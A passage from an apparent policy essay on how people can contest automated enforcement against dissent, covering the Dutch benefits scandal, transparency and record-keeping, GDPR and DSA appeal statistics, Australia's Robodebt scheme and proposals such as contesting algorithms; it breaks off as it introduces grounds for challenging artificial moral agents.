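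This is partly because the Dutch constitution forbids judges to rule on whether an act of parliament is constitutional. They can still apply treaties, however, and in the end they needed neither the constitution nor a treaty. The larger problem was that each judge saw only one family's file, in which the tax office seemed to have followed the rules. Families did not know that a risk model had selected them, so they could not ask a judge to examine the model. A single case brought on behalf of many parents might have exposed the pattern years earlier.

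A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 and blamed judges as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month. The Council of State had been fully independent.

### Guarding the channels of political change

Judges who overrule an elected legislature have to explain what entitles them to do so. An influential American answer goes back to a 1938 footnote by Justice Harlan Stone. He suggested that courts should usually defer to legislatures on economic matters but look harder at laws that burden "discrete and insular minorities", because prejudice can stop the political process from protecting them. John Hart Ely developed the idea in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), which describes two ways politics can fail. People in power may block "the channels of political change" to keep their power, or a majority may keep harming a minority out of hostility, even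 though everyone can vote. Ely argued that judges should step in when either happens, because elections are unlikely to correct the problem.

Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* extends Ely's theory to AI. Her main concern is bias. Systems that learn from past data can repeat past discrimination, and the people they harm often have no say in how companies build them and no way to see how they work. She wants courts to review these systems, and she proposes independent bodies to do similar work where existing law makes a lawsuit too difficult. Either way, the reviewer must be separate from whoever runs the system.

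Ely's point about blocked channels fits enforcement against dissent even better than it fits biased data. Under this theory, a judge can ask whether the ordinance makes it harder for residents to criticise the people who passed it, and whether the cameras make it harder still, without deciding whether calling councillors parasites is immoral. Hungary's Pride ban failed both of Ely's tests because it singled out a minority and stopped that minority from protesting about it. Courts could sensibly presume that a government may not automate the enforcement of any rule that covers protest, and require the government to justify each exception.

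As Katyal acknowledges, critics have long objected that Ely focuses too much on fair procedures and too little on rights. Ely's theory also can't avoid moral judgement altogether. The councillors could argue that abuse drives decent people out of politics, so the ordinance keeps politics open. A judge would then have to decide whose participation needs protecting, which is close to the moral question the theory was meant to help her avoid.

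Several American cases suggest that courts can at least deal with secrecy. Katyal describes a woman in West Virginia with severe disabilities whose public care funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. A court ruled for her because the contractor had given no information about the factors it used. In Houston, teachers challenged a private company's scoring system after the school district had dismissed some of them over their scores. Experts who saw the source code concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores, and the judge said that the right response to secret algorithms in such decisions was "to overturn the policy". As in Glukhin's case, the judges held the lack of disclosure against the authority. This works well against a careless city or an official who uses a supplier to avoid responsibility, provided that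 the person affected knows that software was involved.

Delay is harder to fix. Nearly five years passed between Hungary's 2021 law and the ruling against it. At 4,000 fines a week, the city with the ordinance would issue about a million fines in that time. Judges can reduce the damage by suspending a rule while they consider it. The case for suspension is strongest when software applies the rule, because each week of waiting produces thousands of new cases and leaves fewer people willing to speak. A year's suspension would cost the city some money, but without it residents might stay silent through an election.

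Judges also defer to officials, especially on immigration, security and technical matters. Katyal cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that American constitutional law only weakly limits the state's use of AI, partly because courts give decision-makers so much latitude. The Dutch judges deferred to the tax office's reading of a statute. Automation may encourage deference, since a score with two decimal places looks more like a measurement than an officer's opinion does. A court can resist by asking what the score measures, which is easier when the judge can consult an independent expert.

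The most serious objection is that governments can capture the courts, which removes the judges who would apply the theory. Capture can be open, as with Iran's "moral security" office, which reportedly has its own judges, or it can be gradual. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) reports that Orbán's party lowered the retirement age for judges in 2011 to force senior ones out, then lifted the limit in 2013 so that five judges it preferred could stay on the Constitutional Court. In June 2026, Magyar's government proposed a constitutional amendment requiring Constitutional Court judges to retire at 70, which was the age of the court's president, whom Magyar wanted to remove. The public had five days to comment on the proposal.

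A court is a poor defence against a new majority that can retire its president. This holds even though Magyar's supporters can fairly say that he wanted to undo an earlier capture, and Human Rights Watch agrees that Orbán's party had filled state institutions with loyalists. A government may not even need to replace anyone. Once the April 2025 amendment ranked child protection above freedom of assembly in the constitution, a Hungarian judge who applied it faithfully had little room to protect the march. The judges who could disregard the amendment sat in Luxembourg and Strasbourg, where no Hungarian majority could retire them or rewrite the treaties they applied.

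## Disclosure, reasons and records

Nikolay Glukhin won his case at the European Court of Human Rights although Russia never admitted using facial recognition on him, because the judges were willing to infer that it had. Most people who face a fine after a protest can't count on such an inference, so they have to find out what the authorities did before they can challenge it. The usual remedy is "transparency", which can mean four different things.

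| What the city does | What people can then do | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the public that the system exists | Argue about it, vote on it, or ask a court to stop it | Which people it has flagged |
| Tells a woman that it flagged her | Complain or sue as someone directly affected | Why it flagged her |
| Gives her reasons for the fine | Compare them with the facts and the ordinance | Whether the reasons are complete, and how the city treated others |
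| Keeps records that an outside body can inspect | Have someone check the city's account and look for patterns | Whatever the inspectors may not publish |

A city can provide disclosure, reasons or records without providing the other two. Police in London used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time on 16 May 2026, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). Campaigners knew about it and objected within a week. But a person who walked past the camera could have known it was in use without knowing whether the software had matched their face to a name.

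Telling people individually gives them the proof that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lacked. Inspection can reveal patterns across cases. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, an inspector with access to every family's file could have noticed that a risk model determined which families were investigated.

### Evidence that defendants could not trace

Privacy International's *Protest Surveillance into Courts* (2024) examines what happens when protesters go on trial without this information. The campaign group read judgments and court records, and interviewed activists, lawyers and civil society organisations that had fought surveillance evidence. Its research covered countries including Serbia, Russia, India, Thailand, Uganda, Colombia, Britain and France. It found that defendants often could not learn how the police had gathered material, who had handled it or what they had left out. The findings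 show several ways this problem arises, but they can't establish how common it is, because the group looked for disputed cases and heard about many of them from the defence.

After climate protests in Serbia in 2021, the authorities charged hundreds of people with traffic offences, in effect for jaywalking. The government had installed thousands of cameras equipped for facial recognition but denied using them to identify protesters. Serbia's data protection authority accepted that officers had recognised the protesters by direct observation. A defence lawyer told Privacy International that he doubted this because local police in other parts of the country had arrested many of the people who attended the Belgrade protests.

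When protesters appealed, officers could not or would not tell the court how they had identified them. Some credited an unnamed person "from the IT department", whom the defence could not call as a witness. Many protesters won anyway, because Serbian law required the police to have seen the traffic offence themselves. The secrecy hurt the prosecution only because of this rule, and protesters would lose the defence if parliament removed it. The appeals did not reveal whether the police had used facial recognition.

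In France, the authorities confined environmental activists to their homes based on intelligence reports, which usually carry no date. An activist who doesn't know when the police gathered information can hardly show that it was out of date or that they had no legal power to collect it. In earlier Thai cases, officials avoided a ban on unlawfully obtained digital evidence by testifying that it came from "secret investigations". In India, somebody used malware to plant incriminating files on activists' computers. Lower courts accepted the files and refused bail, but the Supreme Court later examined them and found them weak.

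Surveillance records can also help the defence. Two Black Lives Matter protesters in Britain were tried for assaulting police officers and acquitted after the court found that the prosecution had deliberately withheld body-camera footage. Their lawyers say the footage shows officers pushing and striking the protesters.

Privacy International wants a judge to oversee a review of all such material before it can be used at trial. Police would log when they obtained each item and what they did with it, and give the log to the defence. An independent expert could test the evidence, and someone would search the unused material for anything that helps the accused. The group also argues that using unlawfully gathered surveillance evidence should automatically make a trial unfair. The European Court of Human Rights has not accepted this, and asks whether the proceedings as a whole were fair. The log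 would be useful under either approach, since a defendant needs to know how the police got the evidence before she can argue that they broke the law.

### When a true explanation is no help

Suppose the city does give accurate reasons. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that this is still not enough to challenge a decision. They distinguish recourse, which means learning what to change to get a different result, from contestability, which means having evidence that the decision was wrong.

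Common explanation methods are better at showing that a model makes mistakes than at showing that it made one about a particular person. A counterfactual explanation, for example, finds a small change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. If the model treats two almost identical people differently and nothing justifies the difference, it has made a mistake about one of them, but the explanation doesn't show which one. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other popular methods. Even when an explanation conflicts with sound common sense, it shows only that the model goes wrong somewhere near the person's case.

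In a hypothetical case, a city bans a march and fines everyone who joins it. Its software estimates from phone locations and public posts how likely each resident is to have taken part, and fines anyone who scores above 0.8. A baker scores 0.86. The city explains, "You were near the march and shared its poster." Both statements are true, but her shop is on the route, and she shared the poster to warn customers that the street would be closed.

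She has nothing to correct. A counterfactual explanation might add, also correctly, that she would have scored 0.7 if she had not shared the poster, but all she could learn from this is to stop sharing posters. When a system punishes dissent, explaining how to get a better result next time amounts to telling people how to conform.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could overturn the fine. One is evidence that the data was incorrect. If the phone record wrongly placed the baker in the middle of the crowd, she could ask the city to run the model again with her real position. She would need to see the data and be able to test the model with different inputs.

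Another is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the city trains 100 models on the same data, and 70 would fine the baker while 30 would not. Then 30 models are wrong about her if the data justify a fine, and 70 are wrong if they don't. So if the city has no reason to trust its chosen model more than the others, its decision has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

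The third is relevant information that the model did not use. The baker's till receipts might show that she was serving customers throughout the march. The city's one-sentence explanation contains none of this evidence, though she could at least find the receipts herself.

The method assumes that the city wants to fine only people who marched. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to the decision-maker's principles and don't settle what happens when the two sides have opposing interests. If the baker had marched, better data and more models would only confirm the fine. She would then be objecting to the rule itself, and this kind of evidence can't support that objection.

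Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting* describes a Colombian case with some of the same features. After the 2021 national strike, a Bogotá court upheld the convictions of four activists on charges including terrorism. The prosecution relied heavily on intercepted messages, but it also cited the activists' membership of open WhatsApp groups where people had shared posts that allegedly incited vandalism. It did not prove that the activists had created the groups. Their membership was easy to verify, and the dispute was about what it meant.

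Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most systems on the Act's high-risk list. A person can use this right if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on her and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The city's sentence about the poster, with a line about the software, might be enough. Article 86 does not entitle the baker to a second run of the model or a comparison with other models.

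She might not qualify. The high-risk list covers police profiling in criminal investigations, so the city could argue that an administrative fine falls outside it. Other EU or national laws can also restrict the right to an explanation. The EU has postponed most of the Act's rules for the high-risk category to December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, but that article depends on the high-risk category, so an authority could argue that it owes nobody an explanation until then.

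### Keeping records of secret work

Intelligence agencies can't tell every suspect that they are watching him, and they reveal little to anyone else. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 and focused on Britain, had to rely on leaks, procurement requests, public statements and policy documents. It concluded that agencies appear to use AI to gather and make sense of huge amounts of public and private data, and that the software can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It also found that the British government exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its rules on AI.

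The cautious wording is justified. A procurement request shows what an agency wanted to buy but not how the agency used it, and agency heads who praise their own technology may exaggerate. These sources can't establish how often British agencies use AI to watch protesters, if at all, but someone with access to the agencies' own records could find out.

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes that American law require agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively. The logs would count as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Software would flag suspicious uses to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that approves national security surveillance. Forethought also wants national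 security whistleblowers to be free to talk to Congress.

AI agents could be easier to supervise than human officials. An officer who decides to look up a critic may never write down why. An AI agent records its instructions and often its reasoning, and other software can scan millions of these records. For example, a city's face recognition log might show that one officer had searched for 40 people in a month and that all 40 had attended the same residents' meeting, even though no single search would have looked suspicious.

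Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data, so the agency may hold the only copy of the log. Much of the material is classified, and legislators often lack both access to it and the staff to understand it. The FISA court usually hears only from the government, so a person could be the subject of a flagged search and never find out about it or receive reasons, even though inspectors would have records.

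Someone also has to decide what counts as suspicious. If the software looks only for breaches of the law, it will not flag 4,000 lawful fines a week under the ordinance against degrading speech. It would have to look for effects on dissent too, such as searches that cluster around one political group. The log would also contain the name of everyone the city had searched for, a list of critics that a hostile government would want. Encrypting the names and giving only the inspectors the key would reduce that risk, at least while the inspectors remained independent.

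Forethought suggests that outsiders should also file systematic freedom of information requests for purchasing records and usage logs. But ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Britain's information regulator, reports complaints that requests written with AI can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret. An authority that doesn't want to answer could use the work of handling such requests as an excuse. Publishing a standard set of records every month would save time for authorities and requesters.

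Logging would be most effective against an official who oversteps the law, because it creates evidence he can't easily remove. It would be much less effective against a government whose allies run the oversight committee, since they could ignore every flag.

### When disclosure silences people

In June 2025, a police officer in a helicopter over Los Angeles told protesters through a loudspeaker, "I have all of you on camera. I'm going to come to your house." Biometric Update reported that many people took it as a real threat. Disclosing the surveillance this way probably frightened the protesters more than a hidden camera would have.

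Publishing footage of protests can also suppress dissent. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance* describes how police in Portland, Oregon, livestreamed nightly protests on Twitter and zoomed in on people's faces, until a court stopped them. The livestreams meant protesters had to worry about their employers and violent militias as well as the police.

Experiments confirm that information about surveillance can deter people by itself. The best causal evidence comes from *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, in which Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in 2023 and sent each of them 19 prompts. Each prompt included a short notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, with a random 70 per cent chance that both mentioned the tracking of people's data. For example, a control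 article might describe new abortion bans in American states, while the tracking version described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans.

After reading about tracking, people felt less comfortable sharing an opinion on the subject, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information fell by about 13 per cent, and the odds that they would disclose something personal fell by about 23 per cent. These effects are modest, but each came from one short reading, and the researchers hadn't changed how anyone was tracked. The study mostly measured comfort rather than behaviour, and it concerned everyday topics in a democracy, so it can't show how many people would stay away from a banned march. The researchers also left out two subjects on which the articles had not made people feel more watched, which may make the effects look slightly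 larger.

An older study measured what people did. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports Jon Penney's finding that visits to Wikipedia articles about terror groups and their methods dropped by nearly 30 per cent after the June 2013 revelations about American online surveillance. The surveillance was already happening before it became public. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause, but a drop that coincides with the news is hard to explain otherwise.

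Losing anonymity can have a larger effect. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) describes an experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht in which 298 students voted on a controversial question. When the researchers linked names to votes, abstentions rose from 21.7 to 37.1 per cent, and support for the socially controversial position fell from 43.4 to 22.9 per cent. The students feared other people's opinions rather than the police, but a city would create the same pressure by publishing the names of people it fined.

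Secret surveillance can suppress protest without frightening anyone beforehand, because it helps the police find organisers early. These results are therefore not a good reason to keep surveillance secret. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper on China, compared the locations of street cameras with those of 136,330 protests. Visible cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and seem to have pushed some of it a little further away. Facial recognition was associated with fewer protests across whole cities. Cities did not acquire the technology at random, so something else may explain part of the difference, but the pattern suggests that identifying people reduces protest more than letting them see a camera does.

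People also tend to learn about hidden systems through arrests and leaks, as Wikipedia's readers did in 2013, and then have no reliable information about the systems' limits. Fear of announced surveillance may at least fade. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, find that surveillance has less effect on obedience in China as people get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

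What an authority discloses probably matters as much as whether it discloses anything. Festic and colleagues cite an experiment with 500 Austrian students in which teaching people about data collection did not make them more cautious. A lesson about how a system works is different from an officer's threat. The city could announce what its cameras do not record, when it deletes the footage and who checks the deletion. People would have good reason to believe the announcement only if an independent inspector confirmed it, so the city needs records to support its public notice. Neither the Swiss nor the Austrian experiment tested whether such assurances would bring people back to the square.

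Even complete records of punishment leave out people who were deterred from dissent. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revealed and Concealed Repression* that when activists expect punishment and give up, the state has no need to punish them, so arrests can fall as repression succeeds. They built a model that estimates hidden repression from visible cases and opinion surveys about the opposition. In its estimates for Russia between 2020 and 2025, visible repression rose while total repression stayed close to its maximum. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how governments and activists behave, but arrest counts miss deterred activists even if those assumptions are wrong.

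If the city's fines for degrading speech fell from 4,000 a week to 40, the city could present this as tolerance in its annual report, when residents might have stopped criticising councillors. Someone who decides not to hold up a placard receives no notice or explanation and has no decision to appeal. An outside body could look for this self-censorship by counting applications to demonstrate and by asking residents anonymously what they have stopped saying, although the most frightened may not believe the survey is anonymous.

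## Appeals by the people sanctioned

People who are fined after speaking out, or whose posts a platform deletes, have a decision they can appeal. For most of them, an appeal is the only affordable remedy. It usually requires no lawyer, and an official who has fined the wrong person can correct the mistake in minutes. How much an appeal helps dissenters depends on the procedure, especially on what they may argue and whether they must pay the fine before the appeal is decided.

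Two European laws show how such procedures work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over decisions that software makes about them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, lets users challenge the removal of their posts. If the woman with the placard posted a photograph of it and the platform deleted the photograph as harassment, she might use the GDPR to challenge the city's fine and the DSA to challenge the deletion.

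### From the notice to the outcome

| Step | GDPR right to contest | Complaint to the platform (DSA) | Out-of-court dispute body (DSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The authority must disclose that it makes fully automated decisions | The platform must give reasons and list the ways to appeal | The platform must mention this route in the same notice |
| Time limit | None for the person; the authority normally has a month to reply | At least six months | Each body sets its own |
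| What she may argue | That the decision about her is wrong | That the post broke neither the law nor the platform's terms | Much the same |
| Who decides | A person at the authority | The platform, which may not rely on software alone | Independent reviewers |
| Is the sanction suspended? | Not automatically | Not automatically | Not automatically |
| Does a win change the system? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily, and the platform need not comply |

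The GDPR gives people weaker rights against a city's automated decisions than against a bank's. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, the article expressly guarantees the customer the right to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the automation, as it would for a municipal fine, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect people. Police work falls under a separate directive, whose main text guarantees human intervention but does not mention a right to contest.

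The city could also argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an employee approves each fine. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The DSA procedure is more detailed, but the European Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they disagreed or supply evidence at the first stage. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made promises by Meta, which owns both services, legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

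The woman could seek an independent opinion from one of the out-of-court bodies that national regulators certify. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how one of them works. She would submit a form, free of charge, within six months of the deletion. The centre would check that the dispute is within its remit and ask the platform for the photograph. Its staff would then decide whether the deletion was consistent with the platform's policies, including any human rights exceptions the platform applies to them. They would consider whether "parasites" counts as harassment under the policy, but not whether the platform should have that policy.

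The centre takes 65 days on average to decide, which is faster than a court, but the photograph stays offline throughout. If she posted it three weeks before a local election, the decision would come after the vote. The GDPR lets people demand that an authority stop using their data while it checks the data's accuracy, but this would not help her with the fine, because the city's record of her name and face is accurate.

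### How many people appeal, and how many win

Platforms need to handle appeals on a huge scale because software makes so many of the original decisions. When someone uploads a video, a program compares it with known banned material and scores it for content such as nudity or hate. The program may delete a high-scoring video at once and send a doubtful one to a moderator. Social Media Today, citing TikTok's EU filing, reports that the company removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review.

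In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A government that wants less criticism online may therefore find it easier to press companies to tighten their terms than to pass a law that a court could strike down.

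Many users appeal, and they often succeed. According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest services' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they reversed 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. TikTok reversed 46.2 per cent and YouTube 9.6 per cent. The total also includes shopping sites, such as SHEIN at 93.5 per cent, so it is a poor guide to how often appeals over political speech succeed.

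These figures can't be used to calculate what share of all decisions people appeal. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630.27 million moderation decisions that eight social media platforms reported for the same half-year, but the complaints come from a wider range of services. The platforms' reporting was also erratic, with X submitting almost nothing for the first 56 days and TikTok submitting nothing on 36 days. Each record describes the decision without identifying the post, so an outsider can't use the database to check whether a platform was right to delete it.

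Very few people go on to appeal to an independent body. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the half-year, roughly one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Lack of awareness is part of the reason. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* (2026), a staff member of Appeals Centre Europe recalls that most people in the EU did not know such bodies existed when the first ones opened in 2024.

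Of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes that reached a decision, 85.5 per cent went against the platform. Platforms probably lost many of these on procedural grounds rather than because their original decision was wrong. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72 per cent of decisions in the year to March 2026 were defaults, which the centre issues when a platform fails to send the disputed content. When reviewers could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. For deleted posts the figure was 52 per cent, and for posts deleted as hate speech it was 45 per cent, based on only 77 cases.

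Most of the cases the centre reviewed came from people who wanted a post taken down. More than 2,100 were about posts that platforms had left up, and fewer than 600 were about deletions. Targets of abuse deserve an appeal as much as speakers do, but this mix of cases makes the 59 per cent a poor measure of how well the system protects speech.

Winning an appeal may also change nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. The content ended up as the body had recommended in almost 90 per cent of its TikTok cases but only about 13 per cent of its cases involving Meta's platforms. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation tools, so they have an interest in the system's growth, though the low Meta figure does little to promote it.

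The DSA also lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms did so 1.65 million times in the half-year, mostly at YouTube. Many of these complaints may well have been baseless, but a platform could easily mistake someone who objects to a rule on principle for a nuisance, because she may file a series of complaints that have no chance under that rule.

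### An illustrative sum

Reversal rates cover only the sanctions that people appeal, so they can leave out most errors. In a hypothetical example, an authority imposes 1,000,000 sanctions a year, and 20,000 of them (2 per cent) are errors of application. If 5 per cent of the people wrongly sanctioned appeal, and 60 per cent of those 1,000 appeals succeed, the authority corrects 600 errors and leaves the other 19,400 (97 per cent) in place.

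| Illustrative case | Errors corrected | Errors that stand | Help for the 980,000 people correctly caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% appeal and 60% win | 600 | 19,400 | None |
| 5% appeal and all win | 1,000 | 19,000 | None |
| 50% appeal and 60% win | 6,000 | 14,000 | None |
| Everyone appeals and all win | 20,000 | 0 | None |

The second and third rows suggest that increasing appeals would help more people than improving reviews. Perfect reviewers would clear only 400 more people, whereas persuading half of those wrongly sanctioned to appeal would clear 5,400 more. An authority that wants to fix its mistakes should therefore make appealing easier before it improves its reviewers, or look for errors itself without waiting for complaints.

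The last column is the same in every row. Even an appeals office that made no mistakes would leave 98 per cent of the sanctions in place, because those 980,000 people, including the woman with the placard, did break the rule. If the rule is unjust, they suffer the larger wrong, and an appeal limited to whether they broke it cannot help them.

An appeal could still help people who never file one, if a successful challenge forced the authority to change the rule or the software.

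### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which concerned welfare debts rather than dissent, shows how an authority can lose individual appeals and continue the same practice. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or other proof, the system spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the difference as an overpayment.

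A student might earn 13,000 Australian dollars in six months of work and properly claim benefits for the other six. Averaging her income over the year would make it look as though she had earned 500 dollars in every fortnight she claimed. The law based entitlement on actual earnings in each fortnight, so the method itself was faulty and affected everyone with uneven income.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set aside one of these debts because averaging could not prove that it existed. He ruled the same way in several more cases that year. The department did not challenge his reasoning before the tribunal's upper tier, where the decision would have been public. The tribunal did not publish first-tier welfare decisions, so other recipients generally could not learn that the argument had worked. The department accepted these losses and kept issuing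 new debts.

The government began to abandon the scheme only when cases reached the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, and the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left no dispute for a judge to decide. Deanna Amato then brought a second case. In November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision, the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people.

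A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", found that before it began officials had received legal advice casting doubt on it, and criticised how the departments handled the tribunal decisions they lost. Its recommendations included publishing first-tier decisions that raise significant points of law.

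Publishing the decisions would have helped a great deal, since the same argument applied to hundreds of thousands of debts. But Robodebt was easier to challenge than the city's ordinance would be, because the department was breaking a law that parliament had already passed, while the city is enforcing its own law as written. Publishing decisions that only confirm the woman called the councillors parasites would not help the next speaker.

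### How institutions resist challenges

Robodebt was not unusual. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, limited who could complain and where, defended the software as better than human judgement, withheld information, or made small concessions and delayed the rest. The cases came from news coverage, earlier research and a public database of AI incidents, so they can't show how often institutions give in quietly.

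Two disputes over American care programmes illustrate the last tactic. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that people received. The state paid back what some of them had lost but resisted an audit of the system, and it stopped using the system only after lawsuits and public protest. In Idaho, officials called their budgeting formula a trade secret. The people affected then changed their argument to say that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required Idaho to replace the formula. Pi and colleagues found that Idaho had still not fully carried out the settlement in 2026.

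Institutions reversed their decisions fastest when the harm was obvious and they had an easy alternative. In 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades, because it could use teachers' assessments instead. São Paulo's authorities kept facial recognition in the metro despite an organised campaign, citing public safety and the money they had already spent.

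Appeals tend to help dissenters less than people fined by mistake. A city that has carelessly fined the wrong person can easily cancel the fine. An official who has unlawfully targeted critics will resist, but an independent reviewer with access to the file can still overrule him. Repealing the ordinance would mean giving up something the councillors want, and Pi and colleagues found that challenges to an institution's core interests tended to stall even with organised support. If the government also appoints the reviewers, an appeal may harm the person who brings it, because anyone who argues that the rule is unjust usually has to admit that she broke it.

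### Proposals to widen appeals

Collective complaints would address the low number of appeals. Both the GDPR and the DSA let a person authorise a non-profit organisation to act for her, but the case may still concern only the decision about her. A stronger version would let one complaint cover everyone affected by the same fault. In the illustrative calculation, if 8,000 of the 20,000 errors came from one badly placed camera, a single successful complaint could correct all 8,000, compared with 600 under individual appeals. An organisation can also complain in its own name, as the American professors' association did, so that frightened people don't have to come forward.

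Pi and colleagues recommend shared tools, such as complaint templates and public collections of documented harms, which would help campaigners show that separate cases have a common cause. They also warn that getting an institution to obey an order is a separate stage from winning it and needs its own monitoring.

Suspending sanctions during an appeal would remove the pressure to pay and keep quiet. Large companies sometimes have this advantage already. Pi and colleagues describe Amazon continuing a contested practice while it appealed against a regulator's fine. Protesters fined under Hungary's Pride ban had no such protection. Suspension would encourage some hopeless appeals, and it would be dangerous in cases involving a credible threat or an image of child abuse. But the city would lose little by waiting to collect a 200-euro fine over a placard.

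The most important change for the 980,000 would be to let people challenge the rule itself in an ordinary appeal. This has a precedent in *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998), where Britain's highest court held that a man prosecuted for smoking on a train could argue in his defence that the byelaw against it was invalid. He lost that argument, but he did not have to bring a separate case to make it. A similar right would let the woman argue in her own appeal that the ordinance is unlawful or that a cut-off of 0.8 distorts the word "degrading".

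A ruling in her favour might still apply only to her fine. To protect the next speaker, the law would have to stop the city from issuing similar fines until it changed the rule or won a further appeal. Under such a law, the Australian department would have had to defend averaging openly in 2017 or give it up.

### Contesting algorithms

All these reforms depend on somebody filing a complaint after the sanction. *Speech Contestation by Design* (Elkin-Koren and Perel, 2023) proposes building the disagreement into the software instead. Its opening example is Manny Marotta, a history graduate who ran an Instagram account reporting the events of 1921 as if they were news. Instagram automatically deleted his post about Adolf Hitler becoming leader of the Nazi party. When he appealed, Instagram only confirmed that the post broke its rules. In court, the two sides could have argued openly about history,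 education and incitement, and the public could have criticised the result.

Elkin-Koren and Perel support individual appeals, but argue that these don't let a society dispute the speech rules themselves. Their main proposal is a "contesting algorithm", which works in four steps:

1. The platform's system marks a post for removal.
2. A second, independent system judges the post by publicly declared values, using norms that come from bodies such as civil society groups or the courts.
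3. If the two systems agree, the platform removes the post. If they disagree, the post stays up until a comparison of their scores or a human reviewer settles the matter.
4. Both systems learn from the outcome.

A city could use the same design for fines. Its classifier gives the placard a score of 0.86, but a second system, trained on court rulings that protect criticism of politicians, classifies it as political speech. The city would have to delay the fine until someone had reviewed the conflict, even if the woman never complained. The check happens before the penalty and runs as fast as the software, so it avoids two of the main weaknesses of ordinary appeals.

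The human workload might be manageable. If a second system had classified 1 per cent of TikTok's 104 million removals differently, people would have had to review about 5,700 posts a day. At a minute per post, that would take 12 people working eight-hour shifts. At 10 per cent and five minutes per post, it would take about 600 people. Both percentages are guesses, since no platform has published a comparable trial.

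The fourth step is risky because, if human reviewers usually side with the platform, the second system will learn to stop objecting. After a few years, the two systems may agree on nearly everything. A fixed set of test cases chosen by outsiders could reveal this drift. Who trains the second system matters even more. Elkin-Koren and Perel suggest the judiciary as one source of its norms, but in Iran that would mean using the institution that runs the campaign against unveiled women.

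They also propose that an independent public system flag illegal posts while each platform applies only its own terms. This would stop a company's commercial interests from shaping enforcement of the law. But the public system would have handled only about one decision in a hundred, because the rest were based on platforms' own terms.

### Contesting a machine's moral judgement

The city's classifier only imitates the people who labelled its examples. A more ambitious city might ask an AI system to reason about whether a remark wrongs somebody. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, sets out five grounds for challenging systems that claim to make moral decisions, which researchers call artificial moral agents. The woman with the placard could use any of them:

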